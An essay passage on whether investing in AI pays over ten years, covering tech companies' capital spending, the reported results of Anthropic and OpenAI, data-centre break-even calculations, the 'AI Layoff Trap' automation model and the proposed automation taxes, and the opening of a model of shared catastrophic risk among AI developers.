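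Leaving the decision to the most optimistic people isn't obviously harmful. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to defer to the group. But even if the optimists turn out to be right, the pessimists will not have stopped development.

### Builders who expect it to go well

Optimism probably influences who starts AI companies as well as who funds them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that some people already thought in 2015 that superintelligence might be very hard to control, and that none of them founded OpenAI. In their view, the people who did start AI companies had found a way to convince themselves that everything would be fine.

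Several of these founders have nevertheless said that AI could kill everyone. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Altman said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Smith reports that Altman later put the risk of extinction at about 2%. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast these figures with the standards of bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some executives don't really believe what they say about the danger.

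Another reading is that the executives mean what they say and think the odds are good. Amodei pointed out that the same estimate leaves a 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine. Many researchers are more hopeful. In a 2023 survey of 800 published AI researchers that Smith cites, about two-thirds put the chance of extinction or something similar below 10%.

People with these beliefs don't have to be short-sighted or malicious to build AI. If they also expect large profits in the distant future, the further ahead they look, the more reason they have to build it. To change their minds, someone would have to convince them that AI is more dangerous than they think, or that it won't pay.

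## Whether AI loses money over ten years

Nobody has held a stake in today's AI for ten years, so company accounts can't yet show whether it is profitable over that period. But they show how much companies have spent and earned so far, which is enough to estimate how much more AI would have to earn to break even.

### What the large technology companies spend

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle spent about $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, 70% more than in 2024, according to the Finnish investment site Salkunrakentaja. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone at $720 billion to $740 billion. SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, could bring the total to $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

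Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. The quarterly figures below, except SpaceX's, come from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. For SpaceX, Quiroz-Gutierrez says only that free cash flow was negative.

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow, July to September 2026 |
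|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $88 billion | Negative |

Amazon's free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. In the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42.4 billion, even though its operations brought in 29% more cash than a year earlier.

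A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. If it pays $100 billion for chips, it has $100 billion less cash straight away, but its accounts spread the cost over the years it expects to use them, as a yearly charge called depreciation. If it expects to use the chips for five years, they reduce its profit by $20 billion a year. That is how Amazon could report its highest operating margin ever in the same quarter that it used up $33.5 billion in cash. A company would have accounts like these whether it was building something very profitable or something useless. Growing depreciation on the new data centres will put more pressure on profits.

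Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also committed to spend more than $3 trillion in future years, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Ifeng's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Of this, $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases, such as equipment and energy. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, almost eight times what it was a year earlier. Some of the money is for things other than AI, including Meta's consumer gadgets.

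These totals overstate the burden in one way, because companies will pay some of the money decades from now. Rent of $15 billion a year for 15 years adds up to $225 billion, which at a 10% discount rate is worth about $114 billion today. But companies' balance sheets leave out most of the burden, because they generally don't record a lease as a liability until the building is ready to use. Murugaboopathy points out in *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* that if demand for AI computing disappoints, companies will still have to pay for buildings that are hard to get rid of.

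Forecasts of the spending go out of date within months. In September 2026, an analyst quoted in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses would generate. Fitzgerald now thinks they are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027 alone. Together with this year's planned spending, that would bring the total to nearly $1.8 trillion before 2028 begins.

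### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Large technology companies don't consistently report what they spend on AI or earn from it. Anthropic and OpenAI do little besides AI, so their results are easier to interpret. The table combines figures from ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue is calculated from its loss and margin.

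| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic: operating result | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Anthropic: adjusted operating result | +$2.2 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| Anthropic: net result | −$66.3 billion | −$23.3 billion |
| OpenAI: revenue | About $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| OpenAI: adjusted operating result | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion |

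By their adjusted results, OpenAI lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic roughly broke even. That difference is large enough to matter, even though adjusted results leave out some costs and the two companies have counted revenue differently.

Anthropic's net losses come mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $10 billion and can choose to receive, instead of repayment, the number of shares that $10 billion would buy today. If the share price triples, those shares are worth $30 billion, and the company has to record a $20 billion loss without paying out any money. In the first nine months of 2026, changes in the value of such notes and similar instruments accounted for $94.3 billion of Anthropic's net loss of about $104 billion. The operating loss was $1.3 billion, on revenue of $33.2 billion.

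The charge reflects a real loss to other shareholders, because the lenders end up with part of the company that those shareholders would otherwise have owned. But it grows when investors become more optimistic about Anthropic, so the $104 billion isn't evidence that AI loses money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the charge rose from $1 billion in 2023 to $34.3 billion in 2025 as the company's valuation climbed.

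Anthropic also earns much more from its customers than it spends serving them. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion running its Claude models for paying customers, who paid $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It spent at least another $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use, by the same article's estimate. If Anthropic stopped research, it would be very profitable until its rivals' newer models drew its customers away. How long developers must keep spending at this rate may matter more to a ten-year investor than any of this year's results.

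So far Anthropic has used up little of its investors' money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that by the end of June it had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion. But it has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and expects to incur half of that before December 2030. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, about one and a half times the company's annual revenue at the latest quarter's pace.

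### What $1 trillion of data centres must earn

Suppose a company spends $1 trillion on data centres and wants a return of 10% a year. The amount it must earn each year depends on how long the equipment lasts. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its latest spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres, so assume $650 billion for chips and related equipment and $350 billion for buildings. Assume also that the buildings last 20 years, each asset's earnings stay the same from year to year, nothing has any resale value, and there are no taxes.

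An asset that costs C and lasts n years must then bring in

C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

each year, after running costs such as electricity and staff, to return a yearly rate r. At 10%, chips that last five years need $650 billion × 0.1 / (1 − 1.1^−5), or about $171 billion a year. The buildings need about $41 billion. The total is therefore about $213 billion a year before depreciation.

| Working life of chips | Yearly profit needed before depreciation | Yearly profit needed after depreciation |
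|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $302 billion | $68 billion |
| 5 years | $213 billion | $65 billion |
| 6 years | $190 billion | $65 billion |
| 7 years | $175 billion | $64 billion |

Profit after depreciation hardly changes, because depreciation already covers the cost of replacing the chips. But customers have to pay for the depreciation too, so their spending should be compared with the first column of profits. Overestimating how long the chips will last is also more expensive than underestimating it. If they last three years instead of five, the data centres must earn $90 billion a year more, whereas if they last seven, the data centres can earn only $38 billion a year less.

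Alphabet tells investors that such equipment generally has a useful life of six years. That is an accounting assumption, and a chip that still works after six years may be worth little if newer ones do the same work with much less electricity. Income may also fall gradually. If the chips last five years but the income from them falls by 20% each year, the data centres have to bring in about $286 billion in the first year to return 10% overall.

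If all of the $828 billion planned for 2026 went into data centres like these, with chips that last five years, it would have to earn about $176 billion a year. Spending in 2027 would require additional earnings.

### The sceptics

Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, has doubted for several years that AI will earn back its cost. In 2024 he gave it 18 months to two years to show results. In a June 2026 interview, he said the industry had moved further from making money because it had spent so much more in the meantime (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘At some point you’ve got to make money’*). He thinks nearly all the gains are going to chipmakers while their customers lose cash. By contrast, in the 16 years he covered semiconductor shares, chipmakers had always done well when their customers did.

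Covello concedes that he underestimated consumers' appetite for AI and that the technology has improved rapidly, and he doesn't rule out that it will eventually become profitable. He had predicted that companies would spend less if their share prices lagged, but they spent more. His mistake weakens the case for relying on investors to restrain AI. Alphabet's shares fell 13% in a day after it reported results in October 2026, but it still expects to increase its spending significantly in 2027.

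For Covello, everything depends on whether the businesses that buy AI make or save money with it. Lichtenberg cites MIT research in which 95% of organisations reported no return from their AI pilots. Anthropic's latest figures suggest otherwise. Financial Express reports that about 250 customers each paid Anthropic at least $10 million over the past year, and that existing customers now spend roughly nine times as much as they did a year ago. A ninefold increase is hard to explain if most of them get nothing from AI, although businesses can overpay for fashionable technology.

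Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, made a simpler argument on The Verge's Decoder podcast in late 2025. He estimated that a data centre using one gigawatt of power costs about $80 billion to build and equip, so the roughly 100 gigawatts that companies had announced would cost $8 trillion. The companies would need about $800 billion of profit a year just to pay the interest, and he saw no way of earning that. That figure is 10% of the cost and doesn't include replacing the chips, which he expected to be necessary after five years. With replacement included, the method used above gives about $1.7 trillion a year before depreciation. Krishna's calculation is sound, but companies don't have to build everything they announce, and can stop at 30 gigawatts if those aren't profitable.

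Goldman Sachs analysts reached a similar conclusion early in 2026, according to Salkunrakentaja. They calculated that if the large technology companies invested an average of $500 billion a year for three years, the companies would need more than $1 trillion in yearly profit to maintain the returns their investors were used to. Other analysts were forecasting a profit of about $450 billion for 2026. Yearly spending has since passed $500 billion.

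But the returns investors were used to are a high standard. By the method above, $1.5 trillion of data centres needs to earn about $98 billion a year after depreciation to return 10%, far less than the gap of at least $550 billion that Goldman found. A company whose return on capital falls from 30% to 15% disappoints its shareholders but still makes a profit. The Goldman estimate is good evidence that AI will lower these companies' profit per dollar invested, but much weaker evidence that patient investors should refuse to fund it.

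### The case that it pays

Cloud revenue is growing very fast. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had third-quarter sales of $46 billion, 39% more than a year earlier, and its operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Google's cloud sales more than doubled to $30.7 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue in five to ten years. Reaching that would take growth of about 40% a year over five years, or about 18% a year over ten.

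Costs have also fallen relative to revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that each dollar Anthropic spent on computing brought in 40 cents of revenue in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, after Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, this fell to about $1.71, still more than four times the early 2025 figure.

Companies also say they sell capacity about as fast as they can install it. Jassy told investors that customers were "gobbling it up", as D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Anthropic says its customers want more than it can supply. Xu (许) reports in *美股科技巨头财报季留下的悬念* that by mid-2026 Amazon, Google and Microsoft had signed cloud contracts for nearly $1.7 trillion of future business, more than double the figure a year before.

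Full data centres are reassuring, but they don't guarantee a 10% return, because a company can fill them by charging too little. Some of the demand also comes from AI developers, who pay partly with investors' money. OpenAI loses more than a dollar for each dollar it earns, so some of what it pays cloud companies for computing power comes from its investors. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of about $252 billion, equal to roughly 15% of those contracts, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its payments are better evidence of demand, because its own customers now cover most of its costs.

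Optimists can also accept that AI will probably lose money and invest anyway. Suppose a $100 stake has a 10% chance of being worth $2,500 in ten years and a 90% chance of being worth $50. On average it will be worth $295, or about $114 today at a 10% discount rate, so it is a good investment even though it loses half its value nine times out of ten. Investors call this option value. They risk a limited amount for a chance at a far larger gain, such as the gain from owning part of a company whose AI does much of the world's work.

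Amazon has already gained from a bet like this, recording $53.4 billion of non-operating income before tax in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from its stake in Anthropic (Amazon, 2026). Much of such a gain is unrealized and depends on what other investors think Anthropic is worth. Option value is also greatest when an investor can stop paying after bad news, and companies that sign 15-year leases have given up some of that freedom.

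The argument depends heavily on the probabilities. If the chance of the $2,500 payoff is 5% instead of 10%, the stake is worth about $67 today, and a careful investor should refuse it. Nobody can tell from company accounts whether the chance is 5% or 10%.

### A losing industry with winning firms

Suppose five developers spend $100 billion each, and customers choose one of them. The winner's profits are worth $300 billion today and the others earn nothing. The industry as a whole loses $200 billion, but the winner's investors triple their money. An investor who puts the same amount into all five gets back 60 cents on the dollar. One who puts everything into a single company breaks even on average if that company has a one in three chance of winning.

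If the backers of five companies each believe their company has a 40% chance of winning, all five companies get funded. Those chances add up to 200%, so some backers must be too optimistic. None of them can tell that they are the ones, because they know a lot about the company they funded and much less about what its rivals are developing.

Recent results give several groups of investors some reason for hope. Anthropic leads on revenue and is close to breaking even. OpenAI fell behind it this year, then cut prices, released competitive models and grew by nearly 50% in a quarter, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Google designs its own chips. When the lead can change within months, investing in the company in second or third place isn't obviously foolish.

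There may also be several winners, or the winner may not be a developer. If Covello is right, chipmakers have won so far, though he doesn't expect this to last and now prefers the shares of the large cloud companies. Amazon sells computing to both Anthropic and OpenAI and owns part of Anthropic, so it can do well whichever of them does better.

An established company can have good reason to make an investment that leaves it poorer. Google's search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026 but only 12% in the third, as people read AI summaries instead of clicking on links, and Google doesn't yet earn as much from the summaries. Suppose an old business is worth $100 billion. If the company spends $50 billion on AI, it keeps $80 billion of that value, which leaves it with $30 billion after the spending. If it spends nothing, rivals take most of its customers and it keeps $10 billion.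 The company should therefore invest, even though its shareholders end up $70 billion poorer than if nobody had developed AI.

### What a ten-year investor could believe

Xu counts more than $1.1 trillion in capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta from 2023 to June 2026. Their plans for the rest of 2026 and the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald expects in 2027 would bring the total to about $2.5 trillion. If all of it went into data centres with chips that last five years, the data centres would have to earn about $530 billion a year before depreciation to return 10%.

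The cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft together sell about $410 billion a year. If they grow by 40% a year for two more years, they will sell about $800 billion, enough to earn the required $530 billion if running costs take no more than a third of sales. The comparison is rough, because part of the spending supports advertising, online shopping and other businesses, and part of the cloud revenue has nothing to do with AI. But it suggests that the industry needs several more years of rapid but plausible growth. If chips lasted only three years, the industry would have to earn about $760 billion, which would be much harder.

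Anthropic could become one of the most profitable companies in the world and still be a poor investment for someone who paid too much for its shares. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. Its revenue would have to grow by 50% to 60% a year from its latest quarterly pace. Before its listing in November, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. An investor who buys at that valuation and wants 10% a year needs the company to be worth about $3.6 trillion in 2036, assuming that it pays no dividends and issues no new shares. If investors then value it at 25 times its yearly profit, it would have to earn about $145 billion a year.

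Growth is the most important thing to watch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that Anthropic can easily meet its commitments if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its products is close to saturation. Its revenue grew by 47% in the latest quarter, down from 144% in the quarter before. Investors can't yet tell whether growth slowed because of a temporary shortage of computing power or stronger competition from OpenAI, or whether a lasting slowdown has begun. According to Asianet Newsable's *Investors Seek Clarity on AI Investment Returns and Tech Strategy* (2026), Goldman Sachs found that several of investors' questions about the large companies' strategies remain largely unanswered, including what returns to expect over the next two to five years.

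A careful investor could therefore expect the AI industry as a whole to earn less than 10% a year over the next decade, which would be disappointing but not necessarily a loss. Another careful investor could expect it to pay well, and either could sensibly own shares in a company they expect to win. It is much harder to justify confidence that AI will lose money over ten years, and without that confidence an investor has no strong financial reason to stay out.

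## Whether firms hold back when automation removes their own customers

One reason for companies to stay out of AI is that replacing their workers could lose them the customers they depend on. In the March 2026 paper *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University model this risk mathematically and ask why firms that foresee it wouldn't stop replacing workers.

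The firms in the model are businesses that use AI, such as insurers or call centres, rather than the developers that build it. They matter to AI investors because they are the developers' customers. The model assumes they know exactly how much demand automation will destroy, so it is a good test of whether foresight can make firms hold back.

### Why each firm automates too much

Suppose that several identical firms sell to the same customers, including one another's workers. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate, called a. Its choice depends on four quantities:

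- s is the saving per task, meaning the wage minus the cost of using AI instead.
- ℓ is the demand lost per task, meaning the spending that all the firms together lose when AI replaces one worker. It is smaller if displaced workers find other income, or if they spent little on these firms' products to begin with.
- N is the number of firms.
- k is the friction, which measures how quickly it gets harder to automate more. Automating a share a of the tasks costs (k/2) × a² per worker.

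Compared with no automation, a firm's profit per worker changes by

s × a − ℓ × A − (k/2) × a²

where A is the average share that all the firms automate. When a firm automates one more task, it saves s and pays k × a in extra friction. The sector loses ℓ in sales, but the firm shares that loss equally with its rivals and bears only ℓ/N. It therefore keeps automating until s − ℓ/N − k × a = 0, which gives

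a = (s − ℓ/N) / k

Rivals' choices don't appear in this formula, so automating this much is a dominant strategy. If the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole of ℓ and automate only (s − ℓ)/k. (If either formula gives less than zero or more than one, the firms automate nothing or everything.)

For example, let the wage be 1 and the cost of AI 0.3, so s = 0.7. If workers spend half their income on these firms' products and recover 30% of any wages they lose, ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With k = 1 and ten firms, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for all of them. Workers lose about 47% of their income, compared with 25% if each firm automated 35% of its tasks.

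| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Each firm's gain per worker over no automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 |
| 10 | 66.5% | 0.012 |
| 100 | 69.7% | 0.001 |

A monopolist holds back because it bears the whole loss of sales that its automation causes. An economy full of monopolies might therefore restrain automation better than a competitive one, as the London Futurists podcast points out in its notes to an interview with Falk and Tsoukalas. An investor who owned all ten firms would want the same restraint, but an investor who owned a single firm would want it to automate 66.5%.

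In this example the firms still gain a little from AI. If displaced workers recovered only 20% of their lost wages, ℓ would be 0.4, and each of the ten firms would end up about 0.02 per worker worse off than if AI didn't exist. They would still automate 66% of their tasks. So firms can keep automating even when they all know that it leaves every one of them worse off.

Even perfect cooperation usually wouldn't stop automation completely. The best rate for the firms as a group is zero only if the savings from automating a task are smaller than the demand it destroys. In the original example, this happens if using AI costs 0.8 instead of 0.3. A monopolist would then automate nothing, while ten competing firms would automate 16.5% of tasks and lose money by doing so. As AI gets cheaper, even cooperating firms want to automate more.

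### If firms could respond to one another

The firms in Falk and Tsoukalas's model make their automation choice only once, so patience doesn't affect the result. In practice, a company usually pays upfront to introduce AI and saves on wages for years after, so a longer horizon would make automation more attractive.

Patience could help firms hold back if they chose their automation rates repeatedly. The following calculation extends the paper's model and is not in the paper itself. Suppose the ten firms in the first example choose their rates every period, pay the friction cost each time and can see what the others chose. Suppose also that they all automate 35% unless one of them exceeds that rate, in which case they all return to 66.5% permanently.

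A firm that sticks to 35% gains 0.061 per worker in every period. A firm that cheats by automating 66.5% gains 0.111 in the first period, because its rivals are still holding back, but only 0.012 in each period after that. Cheating therefore gains the firm an extra 0.05 once and loses it about 0.05 in every later period. If the firm values a gain in the next period at d times the same gain now, those later losses are worth 0.05 × d/(1 − d) today. They equal the gain from cheating when d is one half and outweigh it when d is higher.

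The required weight is one half for any number of firms, as long as they would automate some but not all of their tasks in both cases. This is because the one-time gain from cheating equals the loss in each later period. Each is k/2 times the square of the gap between the two automation rates.

At a discount rate of 10% a year, next year's profit has a weight of 0.91, well above one half. The threat would deter cheating even if rivals took seven years to respond, or almost four years at a discount rate of 20%. Ordinary investors are patient enough for this, but firms need more than patience to hold back.

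Falk and Tsoukalas argue that rivals can't observe or verify how much of its work a firm has automated. But the threat of retaliation still works if rivals' yearly chance of catching a cheat is at least as high as the yearly discount rate, so a 10% chance is enough for a firm that discounts at 10%. It is hard, though, to tell a cheat from a bad year. One cheat among ten firms reduces total demand by about 1% of the original wage bill, but one among a thousand reduces it by about 0.01%, which is too little for rivals to notice in their sales.

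**Irreversible layoffs.** Firms that have dismissed their staff and reorganised around AI can't easily go back. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that punishment would therefore fail, because it can't undo the original breach. But rivals punish a cheat by automating more, which they can still do. Irreversibility does mean that a false alarm would end the restraint permanently, and that the first firm to automate might keep the customers it won, which would make cheating more profitable.

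Restraint raises profits, which attracts new firms that never promised to hold back. Under the paper's formula for partial agreements, if only five of the ten firms cooperated, they would automate 52.5% each while the other five automated 66.5%. The members would gain 0.021 per worker and the outsiders 0.036. All ten would do better than under full competition, but each firm would rather leave the restraint to others.

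**Competition law.** An agreement among rivals to protect their profits by limiting automation looks much like a cartel. The European Union's competition rules prohibit agreements that limit technical development, unless they qualify for an exemption. Firms could hold back without an explicit agreement, but each would have to work out separately that 35% was the target and trust that the others had done the same.

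Restraint is most plausible in an industry that is hard to enter and has a few large firms that can watch one another. Even then, restraint is only one possible outcome, because automating 66.5% in every period is also an equilibrium.

### Forces that might restore balance

Falk and Tsoukalas check whether ordinary market forces would solve the problem. Lower wages help a little. If the wage in the first example fell to 0.8 while AI still cost 0.3, the firms would automate 47.2% of their tasks, although 22% would be jointly best. The gap would shrink from 31.5 percentage points to about 25, but the remaining workers would be poorer.

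The entry and exit of firms wouldn't generally close the gap either, because each firm would still bear only its own share of the lost demand. The one exception can arise when friction is zero, AI saves less than the value of the demand it removes, and entry is moderately expensive. A potential entrant may then foresee that its arrival would trigger full automation and wipe out its profit, so it stays out, and the very few firms already in the market don't automate.

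If AI is also more productive than the people it replaces, each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating more. Because all firms do this, none gains market share, and the excess automation gets worse. But prices also fall, and Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare leaves out what consumers gain from lower prices.

Owners could replace some of the lost demand by spending their larger profits. In the first example, if owners spent half their profits on the sector's products, automation would fall only from 66.5% to about 63.6% under the paper's formula. Each firm would still lose only a fraction of the sales that its automation destroyed.

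### The case for an automation tax

As a remedy, Falk and Tsoukalas favour a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the cost that an action imposes on others. Here it would be ℓ × (1 − 1/N) for each automated task, or 0.315 in the ten-firm example. The tax would raise the cost of using AI from 0.3 to 0.615, and each firm would then choose an automation rate of 35%, which is the best rate for the firms as a group.

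The firms would gain from this tax only if they got the money back. Each would pay about 0.11 per worker. Without a refund, that would leave them 0.049 worse off than with no automation, and so worse off than in the untaxed race. With a full refund that didn't depend on their own automation, they would gain 0.061. Falk and Tsoukalas prefer that the government spend the revenue on displaced workers, which would give investors a reason to oppose the tax. They also warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

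In the model, a tax on profits wouldn't change how much firms automate, because the automation rate that gives the highest profit before a 30% tax also gives the highest profit after it. A universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, wouldn't change it either, because it adds the same amount to demand however much a firm automates. Retraining helps if it raises displaced workers' earnings. If they recovered all their lost income, the gap would disappear, and if they moved to jobs that paid more than their old ones, firms would automate too little.

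*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that existing taxes encourage automation, because an employer that replaces a worker with AI stops paying payroll tax on that worker. It suggests a tax on companies' use of AI. This would add a small cost to replacing workers, but the cost would have to be large to correct the problem in the example.

Other economists have argued for taxing automation on different grounds. Dartmouth's *Study: Slowing Down Automation May Have Economic Benefits* (2022) describes research that found automation was happening about twice as fast as it should, because firms ignore the harm to displaced workers who have little money to fall back on. That harm could justify a tax even if total demand held up and firms lost no customers.

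### Objections

The UBI advocate Scott Santens, in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, accepts that the trap is real but argues that Falk and Tsoukalas assume their conclusion about basic income by treating it as a fixed sum that doesn't affect what people do after losing a job. He says it could help people retrain, start businesses or wait for a better job, and so recover more of their lost income. Falk and Tsoukalas say that their result isn't a verdict on every form of UBI. Santens's objection seems right in principle, but how much it matters depends on how much basic income raises later earnings.

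Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes and AI* argues that a tax is too mild and calls for society to coordinate investment. It also draws on the economist James Crotty's idea of "competitively coerced investment", which companies make because they fear falling behind, even if they expect disappointing returns. This idea applies to AI developers as well as their customers, even if nobody loses a job.

A more basic objection is that the wages workers lose become income for someone else. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) responds to a different scenario of economic collapse, by Citrini Research, but much of its argument applies here. If workers' share of national income fell from 56% to 46%, owners of capital would receive the difference. They would spend some of it and save the rest, and those savings could pay for investment such as data centres. Falling prices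 would also let people buy more.

Falk and Tsoukalas answer only part of this, because they include owners' spending on the sector's products but not a boom in investment, which could support demand for years. Yet companies build data centres because they expect customers, so investment can't make up for weak consumption indefinitely. Some of it also supports demand abroad instead of at home. The economist Jason Furman estimates that the US imports about 75% of its data-centre investment, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*.

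*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models a whole economy, including investment and a central bank. In the model, workers spend all their wages, while rich owners of capital save much of their income. If policymakers do nothing, automation can reduce demand so much that output falls even though productivity rises. But if the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same technology causes a boom. Workers' share of income shrinks, yet in time they consume more than before because the economy produces so much more.

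The central bank might not manage this. At first, real wages have to fall to keep everyone employed, and they fall through higher prices, so the bank has to tolerate inflation. Later, weak consumption may call for interest rates below zero, which the bank may be unable to set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes as well. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the government could replace the automation tax with a subsidy of 0.315 for each task a person still performs. This would change a firm's choice by exactly as much as the tax does, but the government would have to fund it.

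The two models are compatible. Fornaro and Wolf also find that firms ignore the sales they take from one another, but in their model a government can replace the missing demand by keeping the economy growing rather than by slowing automation. Investors who expect governments to succeed have less reason to fear losing their customers.

### Whether AI layoffs are reducing demand

American employers increasingly give AI as a reason for job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks layoff announcements, attributed 54,694 planned job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025 (*Challenger Report*, 2025). In March 2026 alone the figure was 15,341, a quarter of that month's total (Trading Economics, *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, 2026). By May the monthly figure had reached 38,579 out of 97,006 planned cuts (CME Group, 2026).

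The total number of announced job cuts, however, fell to 397,755 in the first five months of 2026, from 696,309 a year earlier, when the federal government was laying off large numbers of people. Employers also choose which reason to give for cuts. One reader of Unpopular Front suspects that AI is becoming a convenient excuse, as shoplifting was for retail chains that closed unprofitable shops.

Even if every announcement is accurate, the cuts are small relative to the US workforce of about 160 million. If employers cut 38,579 jobs because of AI every month for a year, and each cut reduced demand by 35% of a typical wage, the lost demand would equal about 0.1% of total wages, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary changes in the economy.

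In December 2025, *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that Goldman Sachs considered AI's role in layoffs modest and unproven across the economy. Nearly a year later, the bank's economists said a wave of AI layoffs had not yet happened. They expect weak hiring but few layoffs through 2027, with larger effects after that, according to *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026).

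The base case in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market* is that AI displaces 6% to 7% of workers over about ten years and raises unemployment by 0.6 percentage points. If all of them lost their jobs at once, demand would fall by roughly 2% of total wages, using the same 35%. That would be serious, but much smaller than the drop in the example where firms automate two-thirds of all tasks. Gies College of Business (2026) suggests that the transition may be slow partly because computing power is scarce and companies have more valuable uses for it than replacing people. Cheaper computing would weaken that restraint.

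In Business Wire's *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”*, Boston University describes the trap that Falk and Tsoukalas identify as a structural vulnerability rather than an active crisis. The trap depends on displaced workers moving to lower-paid work, as they often have in the past. AI might make this worse by learning new jobs before those workers can move into them. The clearest sign of the trap would be mass layoffs with falling profits, since cost-cutting technology would normally raise profits. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for this sign first in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks.

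A recession could bring the problem forward. According to IBTimes UK, Furman fears that companies will use AI instead of rehiring the people they lay off in the next recession. For now, though, the AI boom may be adding to demand through the stock market. EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026) cites an estimate that stock market wealth accounted for about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025. If investors lost confidence in AI, falling share prices could therefore reduce companies' sales before automation does.

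## Whether a shared risk of disaster restrains rivals

Firms that replace their workers reduce demand for one another's products, but each firm bears only a small part of the loss. A disaster that ended every firm's business could be a stronger deterrent, because the firm that caused it would lose everything too. Firms that looked far enough ahead might then slow down out of self-interest, without any law or agreement.

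Two recent models differ on whether a shared risk of disaster restrains rivals. Tan (2025, revised 2026) concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when rivals deploy a dangerous AI. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh conclude in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that firms may slow down if the danger is great enough. In both models the rivals know exactly how dangerous AI is, so better foresight wouldn't settle the difference.

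### How the disaster cancels out

In Tan's model, two rivals can each deploy AGI. Whichever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of the prize if the AI is safe.
- S is the follower's share of the prize.
- π is the probability that the AI is safe.
- D is what a disaster costs each rival.
- I is what the leader spends to deploy.

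A disaster hurts both rivals equally, whoever caused it. On average, therefore, the leader gets

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower gets

SπV − (1 − π)D

A rival prefers to lead if the first payoff is larger than the second. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

(1 − 2S)πV − I

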